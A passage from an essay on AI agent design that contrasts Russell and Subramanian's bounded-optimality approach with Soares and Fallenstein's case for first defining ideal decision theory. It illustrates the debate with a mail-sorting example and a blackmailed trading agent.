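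Russell and Subramanian take nearly the opposite view. They write that AI researchers have tended to specify an agent that would eventually find the right action, and then to speed it up with approximations. They suspect that such designs are poor places to start looking for the best program on a real machine, and think that theory built on them can't guide the search. They admit that this is unproven. Their own results apply to practice by design, because any program they prove to be bounded-optimal is one that someone can run. But they could exhibit only very simple programs of this kind, and they expect the details of better ones to be arcane.

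The mail sorter supports them. Someone who started from the ideal table would have tried to make the most accurate network faster, and might never have thought of first preparing to reject every letter. The blackmailed trading agent supports Soares and Fallenstein. An agent that chooses row by row pays the $100 million once the virus is out, even on a machine a thousand times as fast. Its designer could spend years improving its forecasts without fixing the fault. An account of the ideal distinguishes such failures from those that more computing power would fix. A designer who ranked whole programs could also find the fault, but only if she already knew that the researcher's decision to release the virus depends on which program she picks.

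Soares and Fallenstein also consider what to do if nobody defines the ideal in time. The agent might work out which decision theory people would have wanted if they had had longer to think, which is very nearly the same idea as the designer's table. But it would have to make that first judgment with the decision procedure its builders gave it, and Soares and Fallenstein aren't sure that anyone understands decision theory well enough yet to trust the agent with even that judgment.
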